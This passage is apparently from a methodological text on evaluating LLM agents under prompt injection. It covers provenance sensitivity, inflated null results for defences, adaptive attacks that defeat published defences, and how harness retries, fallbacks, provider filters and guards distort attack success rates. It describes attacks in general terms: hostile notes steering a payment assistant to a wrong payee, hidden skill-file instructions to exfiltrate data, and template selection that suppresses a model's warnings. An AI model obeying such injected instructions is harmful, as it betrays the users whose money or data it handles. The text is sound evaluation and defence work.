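So far the score has measured whether the agent's action was right, but an agent can act correctly even when the attack has influenced it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to email a contract to Alice. The prompt contains a trusted directory entry, an outdated record and an untrusted note naming other recipients. The agent may pick the right address but would follow the note if the directory entry were missing.

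Liao and colleagues tested open-weight models on 450 tasks in which the model chooses its next action. They added a statement to the prompt and labelled its source as trusted or untrusted, keeping the wording and position the same. The label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported the right answer.

An agent ought to give a trusted source more weight, so a changed action may be the correct response, and these figures are therefore not error rates. A low figure is also ambiguous, because a model would score zero either by ignoring the statement or by believing it whatever its source.

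In a second test, Liao and colleagues deleted one piece of authorised evidence from the prompt, then deleted all the unauthorised statements as well. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with the full prompt, wrong after the first deletion, and right again after the second. In these cases, the model seems to have relied on the unauthorised material in place of the missing evidence. They don't treat the pattern as proof that any one statement caused the error, because they deleted all the unauthorised statements together.

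A tester could do the same to the invoice assistant by removing the trusted record of the supplier's bank details and leaving the hostile note. If the agent then asks the user, it was probably relying on the record, but if it pays B, only the presence of the record had prevented that payment before.

### What a failed attack shows

An attack that the model read may have failed only because it was too weak to work on that model. In that case, the failure is not evidence of whether an active defence works.

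Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how much this can change a result. They analysed stored runs of agents that load skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of work. Attackers had hidden instructions in these files telling the agents to steal data. Four defences each had no successful attacks in 130 runs: asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing scripts before running them, and making a second pass over the plan.

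| Runs counted for each defence | Number | Successful attacks | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defended runs | 130 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Runs whose undefended counterparts included a successful attack | 70 | 0 | 5.1% |
| The same, also matched for how the agent was run | 10 | 0 | 30.8% |

Of the 130 runs, 30 had no undefended counterpart with the same model and attack. Another 30 had counterparts in which the attack never succeeded, so the defence had nothing to prevent. The remaining 70 had counterparts in which the attack succeeded at least once.

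The last step matters most. Undefended attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time in multi-turn runs but only 23.2% of the time in single-turn runs. Most of the undefended runs with successful attacks were multi-turn, but only ten of the 130 defended runs were. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs of the same type, ten informative runs remained.

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The first bounds how often these attacks succeed across the particular mix of runs performed. That bound is too tight because it treats the 130 runs as independent, although they share 30 rerun numbers. The last row is the relevant one for a claim that the defences stop attacks that would otherwise work, and it is consistent with an attack that succeeds almost one time in three.

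In a later experiment by Santos-Grueiro, one attack led to no unsafe proposals and another led to no unsupported requests, so the guards had nothing to stop. Santos-Grueiro treats both results as diagnostic and doesn't count them as successes for the guards.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a well-matched null result covers only the attacks that the tester tried. If $r(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, a test with a fixed set $S$ can find at most the strongest attack in that set, and

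$$\max_{a \in S} r(a) \leq \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} r(a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks open to a real attacker. The gap between the two sides can be very large. In the runs that Bhatti and Vaddina analysed, four attack templates never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 210 attempts. A fifth succeeded in 87.8% of 90 attempts. The templates were used on different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who had only the first four would have reported zero successes with an upper bound of 1.7%.

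Researchers learned this lesson earlier from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advised testing a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 published defences they examined. The developers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but these were too weak.

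Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They adapted their attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' defences with automated attacks that adapt without access to the model's internals. Bhatti and Vaddina report that these attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against nearly every defence tested. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised attacks on open-weight models and tried them on four frontier models. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against three and 7.7% against the fourth. This is weak evidence that the frontier models are secure, because the attacks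 were optimised on different models.

Knowing the target model can help even an attacker who writes nothing new. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated an attacker who picks the best of several published templates for each model. This reduced the share of matched runs in which GPT-5.4 flagged the hostile content from 22.6% to 3.0%. An attacker who had to use one template for all five models gained nothing.

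### Attempts, luck and selection

An adaptive attacker usually gets several attempts, and each attempt is also another chance for the model to make an ordinary mistake. If every initially correct decision had the 7.1% chance of flipping from the invoice example, the share that flipped at least once in ten harmless attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.071)^{10} \approx 52\%.$$

In practice, the figure would be lower because chance flips cluster in the harder cases. But a success rate for the best of ten attacks can't be compared with a single clean run, so the control needs ten attempts as well.

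Hu and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of up to ten sentences overturned an answer that the model had got right in one recorded clean run. The average success rate was 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. For proprietary models on the biomedical questions, the success rate rose from 18.6% after one sentence to 57.8% after ten. Most of this rise may well come from finding better sentences, but some must be luck. Their comparison with neutral sentences is more reliable because it allowed three attempts for both the attack and the neutral sentences.

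Clean accuracy also affects what an attack result shows. Half of the code samples contained a flaw, and without the attack Qwen2.5-7B classified 50.2% of all samples correctly, no better than guessing. The attack overturned 92.4% of those correct answers. This shows that the model's answers are easy to change, but it is little evidence that the attack destroyed an ability to find flaws.

Reporting only the correct answers that become wrong can also hide changes in answers that were wrong to begin with. Hu and colleagues reported both when they let three models debate their answers after an attack. During the debate, 23.7% of correct team decisions became wrong and 4.7% of wrong ones became right. Half the teams started out wrong by design, so the overall error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. If only a tenth had started out wrong and the two rates had stayed the same, the error rate would have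 risen by about 21 percentage points instead of 9.5.

One way to guard against lucky successes is to choose the attack on some runs and score it on others. Bhatti and Vaddina's simulated attacker picked a template using half of the reruns and was scored on the other half. The attack success rate rose from 70.3% to 80.6%, but the two sets of runs differed in how the agents were set up. After matching, the gain was 15.0 points when every configuration counted equally and 2.0 points when larger ones counted more, and the interval for the smaller gain included zero. The fall in GPT-5.4's warnings remained under both methods.

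### The case for fixed attack sets

Developers still have good reasons to use a fixed set of attacks. If every model faces the same attacks on the same tasks, the tester can compare results case by case, and another team can repeat the test a year later. With an adaptive attacker, one model may look weaker only because the search happened to go well. Fixed sets are also inexpensive enough to run after every product change to check whether something has got worse.

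This supports a claim that one model resisted these attacks better than another, but not that either model is secure. Even the comparison can be unfair. The names of the templates in Bhatti and Vaddina's data suggest that their makers developed them against Claude models, so a model from another company might do better just because nobody had designed an attack for it.

Testers can get some of both advantages by giving every model the same adaptive attacker with the same number of attempts. Hu and colleagues did this for 18 models. For ten of them, they also tested an attacker that chose one sentence without seeing any of the target's replies. On the code samples, the attacker with feedback succeeded 99.3% of the time against DeepSeek-R1-32B and 97.2% against Qwen2.5-32B. Without feedback, the rates were 73.1% and 83.1%, so the order of the two models reversed. The stronger attack succeeded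 so often that it barely distinguished these models, but it showed far better what a persistent attacker could do to either of them.

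## What the harness does when a reply cannot be used

A tester can compare an attacked run with its clean counterpart only if the model made a decision in both. Sometimes the harness can't use the model's reply because it comes too late, breaks off in the middle of a tool call or names an account that doesn't exist. The harness then executes a fallback, which counts towards the score along with the model's own decisions.

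### From the provider to the fallback

Suppose the invoice assistant has read the hostile note and must choose a payee. The harness sends the prompt to the model's provider. The request may time out, the account may have run out of credit, or the provider's content filter may block the prompt or the reply. In each case the harness gets no reply and usually sends the request again.

When a reply does arrive, the harness looks for an action in it. Models often surround the requested JSON, a structured text format, with prose or leave out a bracket, so many harnesses repair the text first. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models play a cooperation game in which each reply had to be a JSON object. Their code removes everything outside the outermost braces and adds missing braces. If it still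 can't parse the reply, it asks the model again, up to ten times.

Repairing a reply can change the agent's answer. In one task from *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026), agents score a passage from 1 to 100, and the parser takes the first whole number in that range. A reply that began "On a scale of 1 to 100" would therefore count as a score of 1. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for agents that play Connect Four: the harness must not silently turn an ambiguous reply into a legal move.

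An action that the harness can read must also be legal. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, where agents play Werewolf, a filter before the legality check removes or rejects text in which a player reveals its role. If the test is whether someone can talk a werewolf into revealing its role, this filter keeps the failure out of the game, and it appears only in the log.

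Retries bias the results toward replies the harness can use. Suppose that, after reading the note, the model pays B half the time and otherwise warns that the invoice looks suspicious, without calling a tool. The warning is the safest reply, but the harness treats it as a formatting error and prompts the model again. With three independent attempts, the model pays B in $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of cases, although only 50% of its first replies do so.

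To show such effects, Luan and colleagues separately count invalid first replies, all invalid attempts, parser failures, retries, fallbacks, and legal final actions. The last count means little by itself, because a legal fallback makes every final action legal regardless of what the model wrote.

### What each fallback does to the result

When the attempts run out, the harness executes its fallback. None of the usual choices is neutral.

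| Fallback | In the invoice case | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Hold the payment | Fewer successful attacks and fewer completed tasks, but more harm if the attacker wants a delay |
| End the turn | Close the session with the remaining steps undone | As above, but larger, because the agent also loses its later actions |
| Repeat the last value | Pay the same account as last time | The agent looks steadier, whether its last choice was right or wrong |
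| Follow a rule | Pay the account on file | The score moves towards the rule's own score |
| Call another model | Send the prompt to a second model | The score moves towards the second model's score |
| Score zero | Execute nothing and record 0 | A capability score falls, but an attack success rate counts the 0 as resistance |

A default can favour a particular conclusion. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared LLM agents with people who had played the same game, in which each player chooses GREEN to cooperate with its neighbours or BROWN to exploit them in every round. After ten failed attempts to get a usable reply from an agent, the code enters GREEN, so every fallback counts as cooperation.

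When the players formed a grid, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and agents based on Llama 4 cooperated 29.1% of the time. If a further 5% of replies had been unusable, the agents' measured rate would have risen to 32.6%, closer to the human rate only because more replies had failed. Formatting errors were also more frequent in the first round, so they would have exaggerated the early fall in cooperation, one of the human patterns that the study checks for.

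Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw no parsing failures with Llama 4, so the default does not explain their main result. They built the repair code for less capable models and compared eight other models in the same game. A high cooperation rate for those eight is hard to interpret without the fallback rate. The code writes an error message into the agent's reasoning field, so anyone with the logs can count the fallbacks.

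Hirota and colleagues instead reuse an agent's previous estimate when its requests keep failing, and mark it as a fallback. In their main task, 50 agents estimate the time of an event and update their estimates after seeing those of their neighbours. An agent whose requests fail therefore appears to have seen the other estimates and kept its own, and its neighbours receive the old estimate as if it were new. In a test where an attacker controls one member of the panel, repeated failures among the others could be mistaken for resistance to the attacker.

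The average fallback rate was at most 3.18% in any condition, although it reached 37.87% in one trial. Hirota and colleagues exclude the marked values when they summarise an agent's own answers, but not when they measure how well its neighbours agree with it. Restoring all the values changed none of the main classifications, but they point out that this check cannot show what the agents would have answered had the requests succeeded. The starting estimates were spread evenly around the clock, so carrying them forward tends to preserve disagreement, and the study found persistent disagreement in panels with higher reasoning effort. With so few fallbacks, this bias is unlikely to explain why disagreement persisted in all 20 of those trials.

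### How much a fallback can hide

For a test with one decision per run, let $f$ be the fallback rate, $r_{\text{model}}$ the share of usable replies that do harm, and $r_{\text{fallback}}$ the share of fallbacks that do harm. The measured rate of harm is

$$R = (1-f)\,r_{\text{model}} + f\,r_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose the tester attacks the invoice assistant 1,000 times. The model gives 700 usable replies, of which 280 (40%) pay B. The other 300 replies are unusable, so $f = 0.3$, and the harness holds the payment each time, so $r_{\text{fallback}} = 0$. The tester therefore reports $0.7 \times 0.4 = 28\%$.

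To find out how often the model would have done harm if every reply had been usable, the tester needs to know what the 300 unusable replies would have been. If none would have paid B, the rate is 28%. If all would have, it is $(280 + 300)/1{,}000 = 58\%$. In general,

$$(1-f)\,r_{\text{model}} \;\leq\; r_{\text{all usable}} \;\leq\; (1-f)\,r_{\text{model}} + f.$$

The range from 28% to 58% is 30 points wide, equal to the fallback rate. Ten times as many runs would give more precise estimates of both ends but would not narrow the range. A real harness could have produced either result from the same replies. It would get 28% if its fallback never did harm and 58% if its fallback always did.

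Reading the unusable replies can narrow the range. Suppose 120 of them are payments to B with a missing bracket, 80 are warnings to the user in plain sentences, and 100 are blocked or empty. Counting the first two groups by their evident meaning gives 400 harmful replies out of 900, with 100 unknown, so the rate across all 1,000 is between 40% and 50%. Someone has to judge what each broken reply meant, and that person should not know which model or defence produced it.

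In longer runs, a low fallback rate per decision can still affect many results. If each decision independently has a 2% chance of being a fallback, about 45% of runs with 30 decisions contain at least one. Each fallback also changes the model's next input, so the model makes its later decisions in a run that it would not have produced alone. The formula then describes individual decisions correctly but is of little use for estimating how whole runs would have ended without fallbacks.

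### When the attack itself causes fallbacks

A constant fallback rate does limited damage to a comparison. Let the subscript 1 stand for attacked runs and 0 for clean ones, and write $r$ for the rate of harm among usable replies. Then

$$R_1 - R_0 = (1-f_1)\,r_1 - (1-f_0)\,r_0 + (f_1 - f_0)\,r_{\text{fallback}}.$$

If $f_1 = f_0 = f$, the last term disappears and the difference is $(1-f)(r_1 - r_0)$. The measured effect has the right sign but is too small. For example, at a fallback rate of 30%, two hostile notes that succeed in 40% and 20% of usable replies would score 28% and 14%.

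If the fallback rate varies between attacks, their ranking can reverse. Suppose one note succeeds in 40% of usable replies and triggers the fallback in 10% of all replies, while a stronger note succeeds in 50% of usable replies and triggers the fallback in 40% of all replies. If the fallback is harmless, the measured success rates are 36% and 30%, so the stronger attack looks weaker.

The harness can also overstate an attack's effect on the model's decisions. Suppose the assistant makes the wrong decision in 20% of usable replies with or without the note, and the harness counts each unusable reply as wrong. If the note raises the share of unusable replies from 5% to 30%, the measured error rate rises from 24% to 44%. A buyer should know that the attack disrupted the agent, but these results don't show that it persuaded the model to do anything.

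Hostile text can raise the fallback rate by setting off the provider's filter, by containing stray brackets that end up in the reply, or by prompting a warning in plain sentences where the harness expects a tool call. Fallbacks can also have causes unrelated to the text. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, a study of Werewolf, notes that running many games at once leads to more timeouts and failed requests, and that fallbacks may affect the two sides unequally. For instance, a skipped action could mean a lost kill for the werewolves at night but only one lost vote for a villager. The study therefore analyses conditions with substantially different error or fallback rates separately instead of treating them as clean comparisons of strategy.

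Luan and colleagues traced a difference between two Connect Four agents to a single fallback. They trained both agents from the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and gave one of them extra reward scores written by another model. The agent with the extra rewards won 65 of 180 games and the other won 75. But the fallback accounted for 8.20% of the first agent's moves and 1.35% of the other's, so the win counts do not by themselves show that the extra rewards did harm.

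The ten games that separated the two agents all began with the same 18 moves, which left four columns open, two of which would have won at once. Each time, one agent played a winning column. The other chose a full column and used up its three attempts, so the harness dropped the disc in a legal column that didn't win, and the agent lost. Failing to find a legal move is a real weakness, but choosing an open column at random would have won half of these games on average, so the ten losses also depended on the harness's fallback.

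An earlier run in the same project shows that win rates can reveal little about fallbacks. The harness supplied 32.14% of one language-model agent's moves and 73.73% of the other's, yet the agents won 46.11% and 41.11% of their games, about as often as two small neural networks trained for the game (40.56% and 44.44%). Luan and colleagues keep this run only as a diagnostic.

### Why dropping the affected runs does not help

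A tester might leave out runs with unusable replies and report the 40% harm rate from the rest. This assumes that the missing replies would have been like the usable ones. If all 300 missing replies were warnings in plain sentences, the model did harm in 28% of runs. If the provider blocked all 300 because they contained payments to B, the rate should have been 58%.

Dropping runs can also distort the comparison with clean runs. If the note causes formatting errors mainly on long, complicated invoices, the remaining attacked runs mostly involve simple invoices, while the clean runs still cover all of them. The tester could drop the matching clean runs too, but the result would then cover only invoices on which the attack didn't cause formatting errors.

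A tester who drops every run with a fallback loses a larger share of longer runs, because they give the model more chances to fail. If each decision has a 2% chance of a fallback, the tester loses about 18% of runs with ten decisions and 64% of runs with 50.

Luan and colleagues give an example in which the missing cases were clearly not a random sample. They asked a DeepSeek model to judge 80 pairs of Connect Four moves by giving the better move a higher score. The model failed to return usable scores for seven pairs. It was right on 65 pairs, which is 89.0% of the remaining 73 but only 81.3% of all 80. The pairs came in four equal groups, and all seven failures were in two of them: moves that must block an opponent and moves that create a threat. Leaving out the failures therefore gave these two groups less weight.

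### A game in which the referee ended the turn

When most replies are unusable, a score can almost entirely reflect the harness's fallback. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested inexpensive models on hexfolk, a two-player strategy game written in November 2026 so that no model could have seen it in training. Players build an economy on a small island, train units and capture villages. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. A player can take many actions in a turn and chooses when to end it.

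The referee logs a failure and ends the player's turn if an action is malformed or illegal, if the provider still fails after three retries, or if no reply comes within 60 seconds. It never corrects a move. It also ends a turn after 20 actions.

Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, each played in two versions. In the free-text version, the model wrote its action as JSON. In the list version, it saw a numbered list of legal actions and could answer only with one of the numbers. Each version played 50 games against a player that picks legal actions at random and 50 against a simple script with a fixed list of priorities.

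| Agent | Invalid decisions | Against random (won–lost–drawn) | Against the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 2,966 of 3,026 | 0–50–0 | 0–50–0 |
| Ministral 3B, free text | 2,983 of 3,032 | 0–50–0 | 0–50–0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, list | 0 | 5–37–8 | 0–50–0 |
| Ministral 3B, list | 0 | 1–47–2 | 0–50–0 |

With free text, both models gave invalid replies on 98% of their decisions. A game has 30 rounds, and these agents made about 30 decisions per game, so in nearly every turn the first reply was invalid and the referee ended the turn. The 200 defeats show that these models rarely produced legal moves under these instructions, and that a player who almost always passes loses to one who moves at random. They do not measure how well the models would play if their replies were valid.

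In a pilot, the instructions did not say that a city can train a unit only when its space is empty, and 150 of 239 illegal moves broke this rule. Lucca added the rule to the prompt before the real test, but attempts to train a unit in an occupied city still made up 75% of Llama's invalid moves and 43% of Ministral's. A tester who finds many unusable replies should first check whether the prompt contains what the model needs to avoid them.

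The list removed the invalid moves but didn't produce good play. Lucca had predicted that the models would beat the random player once they could choose only legal moves, but both clearly lost to it. They did beat their own free-text versions, by 41 games to 5 for Llama and 38 to 10 for Ministral, mainly because the free-text versions hardly acted. Ministral's ten losses to a version that passed almost every turn suggest that it still played poorly with the list.

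After the test, Lucca searched the logs for an explanation. Against the list versions, the random player took about 2.8 actions per turn before ending it. Llama took 0.9 and Ministral 0.4, and they usually ended their turns with money unspent. In both versions, the environment mostly received "end turn", which was chosen by the referee when replies were free text and by the model when it picked from the list.

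Short turns are only part of the explanation. Lucca also ran two models on a local computer, again with lists. Llama 3.1 8B won two games against the random player and lost 30. Qwen 2.5 7B took nearly as many actions per turn as the random player. It won 15 games and lost 20, and the test could not distinguish it from the random player.

Lists don't always lead to weak play either. Lucca tested two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Lucca declared the first run invalid and repeated it. In the repeat, one model beat the random player in 40 of 50 games and the other in all 50. The weaker model lost every game to the script, while the stronger won 20 and lost 27. The study covers only one game and inexpensive models, none of them frontier models.

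### What a list of options changes

When the model is given a list of possible actions, it only has to pick one. It no longer has to remember the rules, work out which actions are possible or write valid JSON. The fallback rate drops to almost zero, which also removes the wide range in the invoice example. But the result, though precise, now measures something different, which is what the model picks from this list.

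In an adversarial test, the list can help or hinder the attack. If it includes "pay B", it suggests an action the model might not have considered. If it has no option to ask the user, the model can't respond as a careful assistant would. A model that would have written a warning must choose a number, and the log then shows a payment with no sign of reluctance. A list of approved payees rules out the attack altogether, which makes the decision degenerate.

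The order of the options matters too. In hexfolk, "end turn" always came last, so Lucca repeated the two local models' games against the random player, shuffling the options before each decision. Llama still chose the first option 62.4% of the time, compared with 22.1% expected by chance. If a hostile note told a model with this bias to pay B, the model would seem to resist the note when "pay A" came first and obey it when "pay B" did, even if it ignored the note both times.

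Neither model played well with the list shuffled. Llama's win rate rose from 4% to 18% and Qwen's fell from 30% to 22%, with overlapping intervals in both cases. By the study's own criterion, the random player was better than Llama only with the original order and better than Qwen only with the shuffled one, so Lucca's conclusion that small models restricted to legal moves lose to the random player in any order is a little too strong. With 50 games in each condition, the change may be due to chance, but it shows that a verdict on one model can depend on the order of the list.

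A tester who needs lists can shuffle the options, log the order, and always include "ask the user" and "none of these". Running some cases in free text as well would show how much the list changes the agent's choices. If the real product uses a list, the test should use the same one. If the real agent writes its own tool calls, its choices from a list are weak evidence of what it would write, especially for details such as account numbers, which no list could cover in full.

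### Replies that the provider blocks

Adversarial tests send the kind of text that providers' filters are meant to block. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports 414 failures in the software that ran 470 hostile conversations with agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage. Content filters caused 220 of the failures (53.1%). Another 187 were replies that the software could not parse as JSON, six were login errors, and one had another cause.

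The effect of a provider's block on the result depends on which model it blocks. If the provider blocks the model that writes the attacks, the agent never receives the attack, so the run lacks exposure. If it blocks the agent's own model, the whole system gets the credit, as it would with a guard, but only if the real product uses the same provider and settings. If it blocks a model that grades the conversation, the agent has already acted and only the score is missing.

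Bousetouane treats all 414 events as failures of the testing software, not agent behaviour. When a grading model's output is blocked or malformed, the software retries or sends the request elsewhere, and records the event separately. This is better than giving the agent a zero when a grader fails. However, the events are counted by type of failure, so the counts don't show whether the blocks were concentrated in the most hostile conversations.

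Sending a request elsewhere can also change the score if a different model does the grading. In the same study, the median score was 7.76 out of 10 when a small Gemma model ran the test and 6.27 when a much larger open model did. Bousetouane suggests this is because small graders are more lenient. But the model that graded also conducted the hostile conversation, so weaker attacks from the small model may explain part of the gap. A tester should record which model produced each grade.

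Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the software, also writes that no completed configuration was lost to provider problems. This is correct only because the claim is limited to completed configurations. Three of the 50 planned configurations never finished because a provider remained unavailable, and the results leave them out.

### Whether an unusable reply is a failure of the agent

One policy is to count every unusable reply as a failure of the agent. The hexfolk referee does this in effect, since an invalid move ends the player's turn. The policy suits a test of capability, because an accounts department can't use an assistant that fails to write a valid payment order, whatever it was trying to do. The policy also stops a model from improving its score by giving unusable replies on the hardest cases.

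An agent in an adversarial test can fail the user's task or obey the attacker, and an unusable reply is clearly only the first kind of failure. The assistant did not pay the invoice, but it neither obeyed the attacker nor resisted. Scoring the reply as a successful attack exaggerates the danger, while scoring it as a failed attack rewards the model for breaking down. Counting unusable replies as agent failures also penalizes the agent for an expired account or an overloaded server.

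The alternative is to report unusable replies separately, as Bousetouane does for failures in grading. This keeps infrastructure faults out of the agent's score and shows readers how common those faults were. However, the separate count may end up in an appendix while the headline score covers only the usable replies, which amounts to dropping the rest.

Luan and colleagues avoid choosing between the policies by applying two tests when they select a model to judge Connect Four moves. A candidate must be right on at least 85% of the pairs for which it returns usable scores and on at least 80% of all pairs. One GLM model was right on 71 of 76 usable pairs (93.4%) and 71 of all 80 (88.8%), so it passed both tests. A candidate that passes only the first test fails to return usable scores too often, which a better harness might fix.

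For an attack test, the most useful way to sort unusable replies is by cause. The tester can count malformed and illegal replies against the agent's ability to do its task, but never as resistance to the attack. Timeouts and login errors are infrastructure failures. Blocks by the provider's filter count only towards a claim about the whole system.

Of the attacked decisions in the invoice test, 28% would then be reported as harmful, 42% as usable and harmless, and 30% as unusable. A company running the same model in the same harness can expect about 28% of such attacks to succeed and about 30% to stop the assistant from working. A developer who plans to improve the parser needs the range of possible harm rates, 28% to 58%, because any reply that only the new parser can read could be a payment to B.

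## Whose action was executed

A harness can also replace a reply that it parsed successfully. Suppose the hostile note leads the model to write a valid order to pay B. A guard finds that B's account isn't on file and holds the payment. The fallback rate is zero because every reply was usable, and the payment log looks the same as if the model had refused.

This is a substitution, and several parts of a harness can make one. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent design built around checking. It distinguishes gates, which are checks written as ordinary code, from judges, which are models that answer one question about another model's output. Either can reject a proposal. Other code controls the loop without judging correctness, for example by refusing to repeat an action or ending the run. Afoud and Wu call such code a guard, but "loop guard" avoids confusion with guards that block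 harmful payments.

A company that buys the invoice assistant may welcome every substitution, since it gets the guard along with the model. The substitutions become a problem when someone credits or blames the model for the result.

### A log that shows who decided

A tester needs four entries to determine who made a decision: the model's raw reply, the proposal the parser found in it, every change to that proposal with its cause, and the action the environment received. The table shows four runs of the invoice assistant under attack.

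| Raw reply | Parsed proposal | Changes and causes | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to hold the payment because the note looks suspicious | Hold | None | Hold |
| Asks to pay B | Pay B | Payment guard: account not on file | Hold |
| Asks to pay B, with a bracket missing | None | Fallback: no action found | Hold |
| Asks to pay A | Pay A | Reviewing model: a person should see this invoice | Hold |

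The attacker gets nothing in any of the four runs. The model obeyed the note in two of them and resisted it in the other two, but readers can't tell this from the last column alone. The log needs to record every change, not just the net result, because changes can cancel out. For example, a reviewing model might change "pay A" to "pay B", and a guard might change it back.

Such a log can also show that a guard did nothing. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, studied an agent that works by running shell commands. At set points, the harness queried a controller, such as a small model, on whether the agent should continue, change its approach or abandon the task. A guard changed "abandon" to "recover" unless the agent had used 40% of its steps and kept failing. No run ended in abandonment, and the executed actions alone don't show whether the guard was the reason. The recorded choices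 show that it wasn't, because no controller selected "abandon" in any of the 315 trials.

### The share of actions that the model proposed

With these entries, a tester can calculate how often the harness did what the model asked. Let $P_t$ be the parsed proposal at decision $t$ and $A_t$ the executed action. Over $n$ decisions, the share is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A_t = P_t].$$

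A decision without a usable proposal counts as a mismatch, so $M$ is 1 minus the fallback rate and the substitution rate.

The share of decisions at which the model's own action was executed can be misleading when averaged over a whole run. Suppose the assistant makes 30 decisions in each of 1,000 attacked runs, and one of the 30 is the choice of payee. The model asks to pay B in 400 runs, the guard holds all 400 payments, and the harness changes nothing else. The share is 98.7% over all decisions but 60% at the choice of payee. The tester should therefore calculate it for the decision that the test scores, and separately for attacked and clean runs.

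### A recovery message that the model never got to send

In an October 2026 experiment, this share was zero at the decision that mattered. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested a team of sales agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents try to arrange a meeting with a gatekeeper, a program that plays a sceptical research executive at a crypto fund. Fixed text-matching rules decide whether a message earns a meeting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only supplies the wording of the gatekeeper's replies.

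By the third message, the gatekeeper demands that the agents sign a confidentiality agreement through a link. The agents' instructions forbid them to follow or repeat links, so they decline and the conversation stalls. All 15 runs in this part of the study stalled this way.

A message could still get a meeting, but only if it contained a question mark, didn't mention discounts, offered a paid trial at the list price and mentioned tired or overstretched analysts. It also had to match one pattern about the analysts' workload and another about extra research capacity.

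Nakatsu and Wang compared three arms with five runs each. In the first, the harness ended the run when it detected the stalemate. In the other two, it erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent one last message. In the second arm, this message was a fixed text that the researchers had written to satisfy the gatekeeper. In the third, the model was supposed to write it.

| Arm | Planned last message | Message sent | Meetings |
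|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | None | None | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed text | Researchers' text | Researchers' text | 5 of 5 |
| Model-written | Model's text | Researchers' text | 5 of 5 |

The model wrote a message in each of its five runs. The same model, acting as a reviewer, approved four of the messages. A keyword check then rejected all five, and the harness sent the fixed text instead.

The five successes are therefore no evidence about the model's messages. Before the runs, Nakatsu and Wang predicted that the fixed text would win more meetings than the model's. Because both arms sent identical text, Nakatsu and Wang report the prediction as "not testable on unlock" (an unlock is a meeting). They still count it as supported because the check accepted none of the model's messages and the model-written arm used more model calls (a median of 27 against 24). They acknowledge that they added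 the acceptance measure after seeing the data.

Any message that passed the check would satisfy the gatekeeper, but some of the rejected messages might have worked too, because the check was narrower than the gatekeeper's own rule. It recognised three ways of describing the analysts' workload, compared with the gatekeeper's eight, and five ways of describing extra capacity, compared with the gatekeeper's seven.

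The harness didn't log the five rejected messages, which would have answered the question. At this stage the gatekeeper's rule depends only on the text, and Nakatsu and Wang published the rule, so anyone could have applied it to the messages without another model call. The result would still have needed careful interpretation, because the model's prompt mentioned tired analysts and the paid trial but not extra research capacity. Nakatsu and Wang think extra research capacity is what the messages most likely left out. If so, the gatekeeper rejected them for lacking a phrase that nobody had told the model to include.

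In the four runs in which the reviewing model approved the message, code changed its verdict to "revise" and added a standard complaint about missing terms. Anyone who read only the final verdict in the log would think the reviewer had caught the problem.

The zero in the first arm came from a stop condition in the harness, which ended those runs before the agents could write another message. Nakatsu and Wang, however, describe it as a failure of model-only steering to escape the stalemate. The contrast between zero and five is good evidence that the complete system can recover when its designers already know an answer, but weak evidence that the agents would have stayed stuck. They might well have stayed stuck, since in a version of the test with easier acceptance rules, seven runs with similar instructions continued for one more message after the same demand, and none won a meeting.

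Nakatsu and Wang say that their test has a known solution. They chose not to run the model-written arm without the check, because its result would depend on which model wrote the message. That choice is reasonable for a study of the system, but a study of the model would need that arm. In a simulated environment, the tester can keep the check running but have it only record the changes it would have made, so that the model's own message goes out.

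When the harness makes smaller edits, it is less clear whether the executed action is the same as the one the agent chose. Across the study, the harness cut off the ends of 19 of the agents' 95 messages to fit a length limit. Such a cut has no effect if it removes only a polite closing line, but it could prevent the meeting if it removes the only question mark. For a payment, a comparison of the chosen and executed actions should cover the payee, the account and the amount, and can ignore the wording of the memo.

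### When a rule would have chosen the same action

Even if most executed actions match the model's proposals, the model may not have affected what was executed. Suppose the invoice harness pays the account on file whenever the model gives no answer. In clean runs the model also proposes paying that account, so every executed action matches its proposal. The harness would make the same payments without the model.

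To measure the difference, the tester also needs $R_t$, the action that the harness would have executed without the model's proposal. The share of decisions in which the model changed the outcome is

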